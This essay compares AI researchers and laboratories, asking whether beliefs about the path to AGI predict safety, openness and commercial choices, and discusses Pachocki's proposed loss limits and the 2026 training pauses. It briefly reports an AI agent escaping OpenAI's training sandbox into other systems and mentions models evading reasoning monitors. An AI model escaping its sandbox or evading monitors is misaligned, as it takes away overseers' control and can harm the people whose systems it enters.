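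Chollet made his best-known argument about risk in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and tools as well as a brain, and that a self-improving system would keep running into new bottlenecks. A shorter timeline doesn't contradict either point, and he hasn't announced a change of mind about extinction comparable to Hinton's or Bengio's. His support for openness hasn't visibly changed either. The ARC Prize, a contest he co-founded in 2024, still required winners to publish their solutions after o3's success.

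### Two cases in four

Two of the four researchers, Hinton and Bengio, changed their stance on existential risk after coming to expect human-level AI much sooner. Chollet also halved his timeline but did not become noticeably more afraid. Sutskever's fear did not noticeably lessen after he lost confidence in scaling. Chollet's case suggests that a shorter timeline frightens people mainly if they already think AGI would be hard to control.

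Four cases are too few to estimate the true frequency with any precision. Even if they were random and independent, two out of four would be compatible with a true frequency of anywhere from about 7% to 93%, using a 95% confidence interval. They are not independent, because Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues who reacted to the same few months of progress, and Sutskever was Hinton's doctoral student.

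The publicly known cases of researchers who changed their minds are not a random sample. Suppose that 100 researchers change their beliefs about the path to AGI, and only 10 of them then change their stance on safety, openness or commercialization. If journalists write about 80% of those 10, because a pioneer's fear makes a good story, and about 5% of the other 90, the public will hear of 8 researchers whose stance changed and 4 or 5 whose stance didn't. The share who changed their stance would then appear to be about 64%, when it is actually 10%.

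Researchers may also misremember in the same direction, since someone who has changed their mind about both questions may later recall one change as the reason for the other. Asking a panel the same questions every year would avoid much of this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs such a panel, and could ask panelists which methods they expect to lead to AGI each time it asks about major harms.

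## What laboratories did

Laboratories' decisions about whether to publish a model, sell it or stop training it are a harder test of the hypothesis than researchers' opinions, because a researcher can hold an opinion about AGI for years without having to act on it. If laboratories with the same belief about the path to AGI make opposite decisions, the belief alone can't explain those decisions.

### OpenAI, from open research to closed products

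OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. In its founding announcement, it said it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents. Its founders combined this openness with fear of AGI, warning in the same announcement that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly.

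In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. GPT-2 was the first prominent case. In February 2019 OpenAI described the 1.5-billion-parameter model but released only a 124-million-parameter version, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei and Sutskever, who both co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, each later co-founded a rival to OpenAI.

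OpenAI turned to outside investors before it published its scaling laws. In March 2019 it set up a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times their money, and said it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The scaling-law paper, published in January 2020, measured a relationship that OpenAI's leaders were already relying on.

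When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. The first two reasons follow fairly directly from scaling, while the third applies to any powerful model. In March 2023 OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and training methods, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety.

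OpenAI has since moved back a little toward openness. In August 2025 it published the weights of two models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced", but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing steadily stronger systems so that society can adapt to each one.

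Altman also defends selling AI widely. He wants to put it "in the hands of as many people as possible" so that a few companies can't control superintelligence. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* likewise describes a future with widely distributed power as safer. LeCun makes a similar political argument about concentrated power to support publishing model weights, but OpenAI uses it to justify selling access to closed models.

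OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) gives two reasons for building superintelligence despite its dangers. OpenAI expected it to make the world much better, and thought it would be very hard to stop because building it costs less every year and more groups are trying. The second reason depends partly on the path to AGI, because falling costs matter less if AGI needs a new idea.

### Anthropic, the closest match

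Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who wrote the scaling-law paper with six others, co-founded Anthropic in 2021. All four attended its stock market debut in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are the most closely matched pair of laboratories because they began with the same belief about the path to AGI, in the same city, with many of the same people.

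At first their safety policies differed a lot. Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. In a March 2023 essay, "Core Views on AI Safety", the company explained that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic put Claude on sale the following March. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic was sincere, because waiting gave OpenAI the chance to define the market.

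Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies then became more alike. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' dangerous abilities outgrew its safeguards, and OpenAI adopted a similar framework that December. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Kaplan told *Time* that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. His belief in scaling hadn't changed, so competition is a better explanation for the new policy than his views on how to reach AGI.

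Anthropic has also become a very large business. It began trading on 19 November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that it was the first major AI laboratory to go public. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, for its mission. The 2022 delay supports this, but outsiders can't easily check most such claims because they would need to know what Anthropic would otherwise have earned.

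Anthropic tries to share its safety work without sharing capabilities. It publishes many of its safety methods because it wants rivals to copy them, and it keeps its weights private. But information about safety can be hard to separate from information about capabilities. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public needs that evidence, however, to judge how quickly the danger is growing.

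Anthropic publishes some figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

### Believers who avoided products or gave away weights

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, tried to keep its need for capital from forcing it to commercialize. It said in its founding statement that having a single goal would spare it "product cycles" and that its business model would protect safety from short-term commercial pressure, so that it could "scale in peace". SSI has raised $3 billion from investors, which shows that a laboratory that believes in scaling doesn't have to commercialize immediately. The reported pressure for a product suggests that it may have to eventually.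 SSI has also had to compete for people. In 2025 Meta tried and failed to buy it, and hired one of its three co-founders.

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 and publish the result. They released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in June 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022, using computing power supplied by Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. In its paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI argued that AI able to transform society was approaching, that it could do catastrophic damage if its goals conflicted with human values, and that researchers outside the big companies needed large models to study the problem. EleutherAI thus held roughly the same beliefs as Anthropic about scaling and danger, but reached the opposite conclusion about whether to release model weights.

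EleutherAI's argument for releasing models openly was stronger in 2021 and 2022, when open models could do little harm, than it would be for a model that could help design a virus.

The main argument for openness at DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory founded in 2023, is about competition and hiring, and doesn't mention catastrophe. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication *Waves* in July 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary advantage when a technology is changing quickly. He thought DeepSeek's lasting strength was its staff, and that publishing earned their respect and helped attract more people like them. Liang believes in scaling in the sense used here. DeepSeek's first language-model paper was a study of scaling laws, and its R1 model, released with open weights in January 2025, gained its reasoning ability through large-scale reinforcement learning.

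Liang's hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, so the laboratory didn't need to please outside investors. He said in the same interview that its problem was the American restrictions on exporting advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek still sells access to its models, at prices that Liang said should bring neither losses nor excessive profits.

Moonshot, another Chinese company founded in 2023, changed its position on openness. In early 2024, when its Kimi chatbot was a closed product, its founder, Yang Zhilin, told *Tencent News* that a company with a leading model would probably be unwise to publish it, and that companies that had fallen behind were more likely to do so. He also called scaling a first principle and said that a developer needed only a general structure that could grow.

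In July 2025, six months after DeepSeek's R1 had attracted worldwide attention, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. Justin Wong, an engineer there, wrote on his blog that the first reason was reputation, since a closed K2 would have received much less attention. He added that outside developers would improve the software around the model, and that publication would force Moonshot to meet a higher technical standard. The company had the same founder and the same faith in scaling in 2024 and 2025, so neither explains its switch to open weights.

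### Meta, AMI Labs and World Labs

Meta, then called Facebook, hired LeCun in December 2013 to set up a research laboratory, FAIR, which published most of its papers and much of its software. Its researchers never shared a single belief about the path to AGI. LeCun's group developed the JEPA models, while others at FAIR built LLaMA, the language model that Meta gave to researchers in February 2023. Meta made later versions available for commercial use.

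Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained this policy in a July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that Meta's business didn't rely on selling access to models, so publishing them didn't undercut its revenue as it would a closed provider's. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system the way its phone apps depended on Apple's rules. Neither reason depends on whether language models lead to AGI.

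Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. Two months later the company invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to lead a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* describes the name change as part of a wider shift in the industry's language. That July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the new organization released its first model, Muse Spark, without its weights, though it said it hoped to publish those of later versions.

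This sequence fits the hypothesis unusually well, since Meta became more confident that it could build superintelligence, spoke more about its dangers and published less. But Meta was also spending far more than before, and a company that spends billions on a model has a financial reason to keep it to itself. All of this changed within about a year, so the effect of Meta's beliefs can't be separated from the effect of its spending.

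LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and his startup, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion the following March. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told *TechCrunch* that the company would publish papers and much of its code because he believes research moves faster in the open. He also said world models could take years to reach commercial use. AMI Labs describes its goal as AI that is "controllable and safe", which reflects LeCun's belief in safety by design.

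World Labs, which Li co-founded in 2024, expects a similar path but treats its technology differently. It raised $230 million in its first year and another $1 billion in February 2026, including $200 million from the design-software company Autodesk. In November 2025 it began selling subscriptions to Marble, which turns text, images or video into three-dimensional scenes that users can edit and explore. It has published supporting software, such as a tool for displaying these scenes, but not Marble's weights. Li presents the technology as a way to extend people's abilities in design, robotics, science and medicine.

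These two companies have almost the same amount of money, and both reject the idea that language models are enough. One promises open research and expects to wait years for revenue, while the other released a closed product in its second year. The difference probably has more to do with what each can sell now. Film and game designers will pay for an attractive scene, but a system that controls a power plant has to be reliable before anyone will buy it.

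### A speed limit based on next-token prediction

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a safety rule that follows from a belief about the path to AGI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data. He concludes that the best way to track AI's progress is to measure how well the predictor predicts. He published OpenAI's scores, although they would help competitors, and asked other developers to publish theirs.

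Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is the loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column below converts each figure into the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
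|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Small improvements in prediction accompanied very large changes in what the models could do. Pachocki doesn't claim to know which abilities will come next. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers agree not to cross a certain level until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable.

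A limit on loss has the advantage over a limit on computing power that it would still stop a laboratory that found a more efficient method. Under the 2020 scaling law, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 with unchanged methods would take about seven times the compute, but a more efficient method could do it with less. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who prefers loss as the measure for this reason.

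But scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the total of −ln *p* over the passage is 100 for both. A model that divides the passage into 130 tokens has an average loss of 0.77 per token, while one that divides it into 150 has an average of 0.67 and appears to have broken a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would reach a simple per-token limit first. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would fix this problem if everyone used the same test text.

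Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, publishes Anthropic's own curve and says he is eager to collaborate, but gives three reasons why loss would make a poor limit.

The first is that loss measures only pretraining, so it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that o3's loss was also about the same as GPT-4o's.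 o3 therefore scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o without better pretraining, more than twice GPT-4.5's 10-point gain over GPT-4o.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to make the measured loss worse while keeping the model just as capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models goals that people don't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

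Mowshowitz also concludes from OpenAI's graph that the company's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the progress came from later stages of training. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. If the graph is accurate, Sutskever was right in 2024 that gains from pretraining had levelled off at his old company, but the plateau was temporary. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method, and OpenAI concedes that it had little text that its models hadn't already been trained on.

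Pachocki and Kaplan both expect scaling to produce extremely capable AI, and both want limits on it. They disagree about how much of its ability comes from next-token prediction, so they propose different rules. A belief about the path can therefore shape the kind of safety rule a person proposes, even when it doesn't affect whether they want one. Pachocki's suggested limit would hardly affect LeCun's research, since a JEPA doesn't assign probabilities to tokens and so has no perplexity. It also wouldn't cover the brain-like learner that Byrnes fears.

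Commercial interest could explain part of the dispute, because each company is defending a measure on which it might do well. Still, Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 uses a competitor's models, and it would be a good objection no matter who made it.

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned Pachocki's idea into a broader proposal. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence becomes, but also credit commercial competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until somebody settles those questions, the proposal requires little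 of OpenAI beyond the scores it has already published.

### The pauses of 2026

A laboratory gives up more by pausing its work than by proposing a policy. According to Constantin, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped its training sandbox. OpenAI says it did so "at a real competitive cost" and cites this to argue for shared rules, which would keep careful laboratories from falling behind.

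*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The delay didn't follow an incident. Anthropic also paused model launches and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help develop more capable ones.

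How large this sacrifice is depends on the competitor. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

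The effect on the field as a whole is much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic can fall weeks behind its rivals without slowing the field by as much, because the rivals keep working. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, and argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei had already argued that a full pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Both expect very powerful AI soon, so their disagreement is about how hard it will be to control and whether China would cooperate.

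The delays also show how safety measures can coexist with commercialization. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, and its revenue and spending commitments had grown all year. Delaying a future model leaves current products on sale, so the delay cost no immediate revenue. Pausing launches is a harder test of whether the two can coexist, because customers may switch to a rival's newer model.

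AMI Labs and World Labs haven't announced a pause, but neither has had an agent break out of a sandbox and into other people's systems. They haven't faced the same decision, so the lack of a pause doesn't show that they care less about safety.

### Nine organizations compared

A year in brackets marks an entry that describes a particular statement or decision.

| Organization | Path belief | Safety policy | Openness | Products |
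|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scaling | Paused training; proposes shared limits (2026) | Leading models closed; two open-weight models (2025) | Large seller |
| Anthropic | Scaling | Delayed training and launches (2026) | Models closed; publishes safety research | Large seller |
| Safe Superintelligence | Scaling at first, later new ideas too | Safety is its founding purpose (2024) | Keeps some research ideas private (2025) | Planned none before superintelligence (2024) |
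| EleutherAI | Scaling | Wants outsiders to be able to study safety (2022) | Open weights and code | None |
| DeepSeek | Scaling | Stresses talent and innovation instead (2024) | Open weights | Sells cheap access |
| Moonshot | Scaling | Stresses reputation and technical quality instead (2025) | Closed at first, then open weights (2025) | Sells a chatbot and access to models |
| Meta | Mixed, then a push for superintelligence | Promises care over new risks (2025) | Open weights, then a closed model (2026) | Builds AI into its own services |
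| AMI Labs | World models | Safety by design | Promises papers and much open code (2026) | Planned |
| World Labs | World models | Stresses extending people's abilities (2025) | Main model closed | Sells subscriptions |

Laboratories' beliefs about the path to AGI predict their safety policies better than their openness or commercialization, but not reliably. Excluding Meta, which has pursued both paths, four of the six labs that believed in scaling (OpenAI, Anthropic, SSI and EleutherAI) gave the danger of advanced AI as a reason for how they work, and neither of the two world-model companies did. If path and policy were unrelated, all four would be believers in scaling about 21% of the time (15/70). If SSI were classified by its later doubts about scaling, the difference would shrink to three of five believers versus one of the three other labs.

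The four laboratories aren't independent either. People from OpenAI founded Anthropic and SSI, and EleutherAI began as an attempt to copy an OpenAI model. DeepSeek and Moonshot share the belief in scaling but come from outside this group, and they gave different reasons for their choices. Where a laboratory's founders used to work may predict its safety policy better than their beliefs about the path to AGI do.

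Among these laboratories, beliefs about the path to AGI don't predict openness or commercialization. Three of the six believers publish the weights of their main models, and one of the two world-model companies promises to be open. Four of the six believers sell products, compared with one of the two world-model companies, or both if AMI Labs' plans count.

Beliefs about the path to AGI are slightly better at predicting how much money a laboratory raises, which fits the argument from capital needs. Believers in scaling have raised the largest sums. But DeepSeek relied on its founder's hedge fund and EleutherAI on donated computing power, and the two world-model companies each raised more than $1 billion.

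Several of these organizations changed their policies while their beliefs about the path to AGI stayed the same, which helps separate the effects of founding beliefs from those of later pressure. OpenAI was already betting on scale when it held back GPT-2 in 2019, citing only misuse. In 2020 it listed revenue first among its reasons for keeping GPT-3 closed, and in 2023 it listed competition first for GPT-4. The order of a list is weak evidence of motive, but it matches what was happening to the company. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause as competition grew, and Moonshot released its weights after a rival had gained attention by doing so.

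Founding beliefs have had a more lasting influence on what the laboratories build. OpenAI and Anthropic still train large predictors, and AMI Labs exists because LeCun wouldn't give up world models. EleutherAI has also stayed committed to openness, but it stopped trying to match the largest models and turned mainly to research on how models work.

Competition can make a laboratory more open or more secretive. Yang's remark that companies have more reason to publish when they are behind fits Moonshot in 2025 and Meta's early Llama releases. It doesn't fit Meta after Llama 4, when the company had fallen further behind but became more secretive.

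## What produces the pattern, and how to weigh experts given it

Across the field, researchers' beliefs about the path to AGI are only loosely related to their views on safety, openness and commercialization. The relation looks closer among famous researchers and among laboratories whose founders used to work together. How much a reader should trust these people depends partly on why their beliefs and views are related. A researcher who reasons soundly from the technology to the danger deserves credit for holding both views, but one who absorbed both from an employer or friends provides less evidence than it seems. Several causes can influence the same person. The evidence limits how important some of them can be, but we can't yet rank them all.

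### Reasoning from the path, and towards it

If researchers derive their stances from their beliefs about the path to AGI, they should be able to predict about how much their stance would change if the belief did. An interviewer could test this by asking researchers who doubt that language models will lead to AGI how worried they would be if they turned out to be wrong, then asking any who are later convinced how worried they are. So far there is only partial evidence of this kind. Hinton and Bengio became frightened after they came to expect human-level AI sooner, while Chollet didn't, and participants in the 2023 forecasting study expected that even a famous proof by AI would barely change their estimates of the danger. Reasoning from the path probably explains part of the pattern, mainly by affecting when researchers expect AGI to arrive.

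O'Donovan and colleagues found that privacy was the main worry of 5% of researchers who think AGI is inevitable, compared with 2% of those who don't. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00002), but it is hard to explain as the result of reasoning, because the inevitability of AGI is no obvious reason to worry about personal data. The belief that AGI is inevitable seems to come with some attitudes that it doesn't imply.

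Researchers' views on safety and openness can also shape their technical beliefs. Someone who has campaigned for open models has a motive to find language models harmless, and someone who has spent a career trying to prevent extinction has a motive to find short timelines convincing. Bengio is the clearest recorded case, because his search for a safe design changed his view of what kinds of AI people can build.

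Technical skill may not protect against this. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi cites a 2013 study by Dan Kahan and colleagues on how people read data about political questions. People who were good with numbers reasoned carefully in some contexts but relied on faulty shortcuts when these led to the conclusion they already favoured. Their political disagreements were also larger than those of less numerate people.

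The same design would work on AI researchers. Half would see a table of results labelled as a test of scaling, and the other half would see the same numbers labelled as a test of a skin cream. If stances shape technical beliefs, researchers should misread the table mainly when it is about AI, and in the direction that suits their stance. None of the surveys described so far included such an experiment. They measured beliefs and stances at the same time, so they can't show which came first.

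### Interest cuts both ways

In some fields, researchers' conclusions vary with who funds them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of papers sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because a company may pay to study only the drugs it already thinks promising. But it is at least obvious which conclusion the company would prefer.

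In AI, it isn't obvious which claims about danger serve a company's interests. A company that stresses danger may convince investors that its product is powerful, attract worried researchers and encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A company that denies danger may avoid regulation, lawsuits and nervous customers. So critics can dismiss Amodei's warnings or LeCun's reassurances as marketing without examining the technology. Researchers at nonprofits have interests too, since donors would have less reason to fund work on extinction if the danger were small, although most of these researchers could earn more by building products.

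Showing that someone had a motive to make a claim can also weaken the claim as evidence without showing that it's false. If a chief executive would warn of danger with 90% probability whether or not the danger was real, the warning gives readers no reason to raise or lower their estimate of the danger.

Actions are more informative when they require a sacrifice. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, which let a rival take the market, and Hinton gave up a job at Google before criticizing the industry. These actions are some evidence of sincerity, though a sincere person can be wrong.

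A good test of employers' influence would follow researchers as they change jobs, recording their views before they start looking, because people may move to a company whose views they already share. Existing comparisons suggest that employers have only a small effect on fear of AI. Academics and industry researchers were about equally likely to name existential risk as their main worry, although those in industry were more likely to say that the public worries too much. Commercial interest seems to explain openness better. Moonshot and Meta both changed their policies on publishing weights when their commercial position changed, though Moonshot's view of scaling stayed the same.

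### Who ends up in which job

People also choose jobs that suit beliefs they already hold. This sorting doesn't change what anyone thinks, so by itself it can't create a correlation across the whole field, but it can create one among the people readers hear from.

Press coverage can make two unrelated views look correlated. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 250 believe in scaling and 200 fear extinction. If the views are unrelated, 50 people hold both, 200 only believe in scaling, 150 only fear extinction and 600 hold neither. Because many of the 50 take jobs at prominent laboratories, journalists call half of them for comment, but only a tenth of each other group. The public then hears from 25 people who hold both views, 20 who only believe in scaling, 15 who only fear extinction and 60 who hold neither. The correlation is about 0.37 among these 120 people, but zero in the field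 as a whole.

This could be one reason the hypothesis looks better in newspapers than in surveys of the whole field. It could also distort comparisons between professions. People who fear AI are more likely to go into safety research, so we should expect safety researchers to be afraid. A professional forecaster who becomes convinced of the danger may also leave to work on safety, which would make the remaining forecasters look calmer than forecasting alone would make them.

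Surveying all applicants to a safety fellowship, then again two years later, could separate the effect of a job from the effect of choosing it. If the job changes people's views, successful applicants' views should move further than those of similar applicants who narrowly missed a place. Existing surveys of safety researchers sampled people who had already joined the field.

### The culture of AI safety

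People can pick up both a belief about the path to AGI and a stance on issues such as safety from the same professional community. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how this might happen to a computer science student. The student joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, finds web forums about AI's effect on the future of humanity and chooses a career in reducing the risks. The student then takes a job building large language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings.

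Ahmed and colleagues say the invented student's path is a real one. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four places where this happens: forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Money also helped, and in 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried made grants to many of the organizations involved, until his exchange went bankrupt.

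Ahmed and colleagues say that this culture "fuses" moral convictions with claims to knowledge, so people need to understand the culture to evaluate the claims. That is reasonable advice, but their account doesn't show that the claims are wrong. Medical students also learn facts and values from the same teachers, and most of the facts are true. Ahmed and colleagues also chose to study only the safety community. Researchers who dismiss the risk of extinction have teachers, conferences and friends too, so a reader who discounts either group's views because of its social ties should examine the other group's ties as well.

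Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured part of this separation. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classified them by keyword as work on AI safety or on AI ethics, which is mainly about present harms such as bias. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. The fields overlap more than these figures suggest, because about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used keywords of both kinds. Researchers also write papers with colleagues who work on the same subject, whether or not they share opinions.

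To see the effect of community, we need to compare people who share a belief about the path to AGI but belong to different communities. DeepSeek and Moonshot offer such a comparison with Anthropic, but they also differ from it in country, government and competitive position, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of community.

Communities may also differ in what they read. Field's survey couldn't show whether reading the safety literature makes researchers worry or whether worried researchers read more of it. An experiment that paid randomly chosen researchers to study the literature for several months could show whether reading it makes them worry. Neither the short texts in Field's survey nor eight weeks of debate in the 2023 forecasting study made people much more worried, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main reason people dismiss the danger.

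Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers built their own intellectual world outside universities, which freed them from academia's burdens but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. One such strength is outside review. A community whose members mostly read one another will find errors more slowly, especially errors they all share.

### Distrust can spread without anyone being foolish

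Views on separate questions can become correlated even if everyone is reasonable. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén, in *Interthematic Polarization*, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. I believe something, and you deny it.
2. By my lights, you have therefore reasoned badly or relied on misleading evidence.
3. People who reason badly about one subject, or who have poor sources on it, are somewhat more likely to have the same problem with another.
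4. So I should trust you a little less on an unrelated question than I trust someone who agrees with me.

On this argument, people will give more weight to LeCun's reassurance about extinction if they think he is right about language models, and less if they think he is wrong. If enough people do this, opinions on scaling and extinction will be correlated, even among people who see no logical connection between the two.

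The argument depends on the third step, and Dellsén accepts that it sometimes fails. A person can be bad at difficult mathematics and good at understanding other people's motives. This matters in practice because many researchers who expected language models to stall lost credibility after the proofs of 2026. How much of that loss should carry over to their views on risk depends on why they were wrong. If they were overconfident about what neural networks can't do, they could also be overconfident that AI will stay under control. If they only underestimated how much a proof checker would help, that mistake has little bearing on their views about extinction.

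An experimenter could distinguish this explanation from ordinary reasoning by showing people the same argument about extinction with and without its author's name. Distrust of the author can affect readers only when they see the name.

### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argues that people at one remove from a technology can be more confident in it than the people closest to it. One of his cases was the accuracy of nuclear missiles. People who helped produce the accuracy figures were often unsure of them, while people who only relied on the figures had fewer doubts. The greatest doubts came from people hostile to missiles, such as Senator Barry Goldwater, a longtime skeptic. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts fairly high, dips for the people at one remove (the trough) and rises again for the outsiders.

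O'Donovan and colleagues apply this to AI. They conclude from their survey that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain than the public debate suggests, and they advise skepticism towards people with political or financial stakes. Their evidence is that researchers named a very wide range of worries, but people can disagree widely even if each of them is certain. The survey also didn't measure how directly each person works on the most powerful systems. Most respondents were at universities, so they were close to AI research in general but distant from the unreleased models that a handful of companies control.

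A proper test would record how directly people work on a system and collect each person's best guess and range of likely outcomes. If the trough exists, people in it should give narrower ranges than others do, and the actual outcomes should fall outside those ranges more often than they expected.

MacKenzie's idea may still help readers decide how much weight to give a confident tone. Chief executives, investors and officials often rely on results that other people produced, so their certainty is weaker evidence than an engineer's account of a recent failure. But readers can't use the trough to judge which side is right. An official can be overconfident that AI is safe or that it is deadly, and a critic outside the work may be ignorant of it or may notice what its supporters prefer not to discuss.

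### How many opinions are there?

Agreement between experts is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated, whatever causes them to share views. This is easiest to see with numerical estimates, such as the year AGI will arrive.

Let each of *n* experts make an error with variance σ², where variance is the average squared size of the error (assuming that errors average out to zero over many questions). Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of the error in their average is

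σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

If the experts were independent, *r* would be zero and the variance would be σ²/*n*. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) defines the effective number of people as the number of independent ones whose average would be equally accurate. Setting the variance above equal to σ² divided by that number gives

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

For 100 experts and *r* = 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. If each expert's guess about the date is typically off by 10 years, the average of 100 guesses would typically be off by one year if they were independent, and by about five and a half years with *r* = 0.3.

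| Number of experts | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
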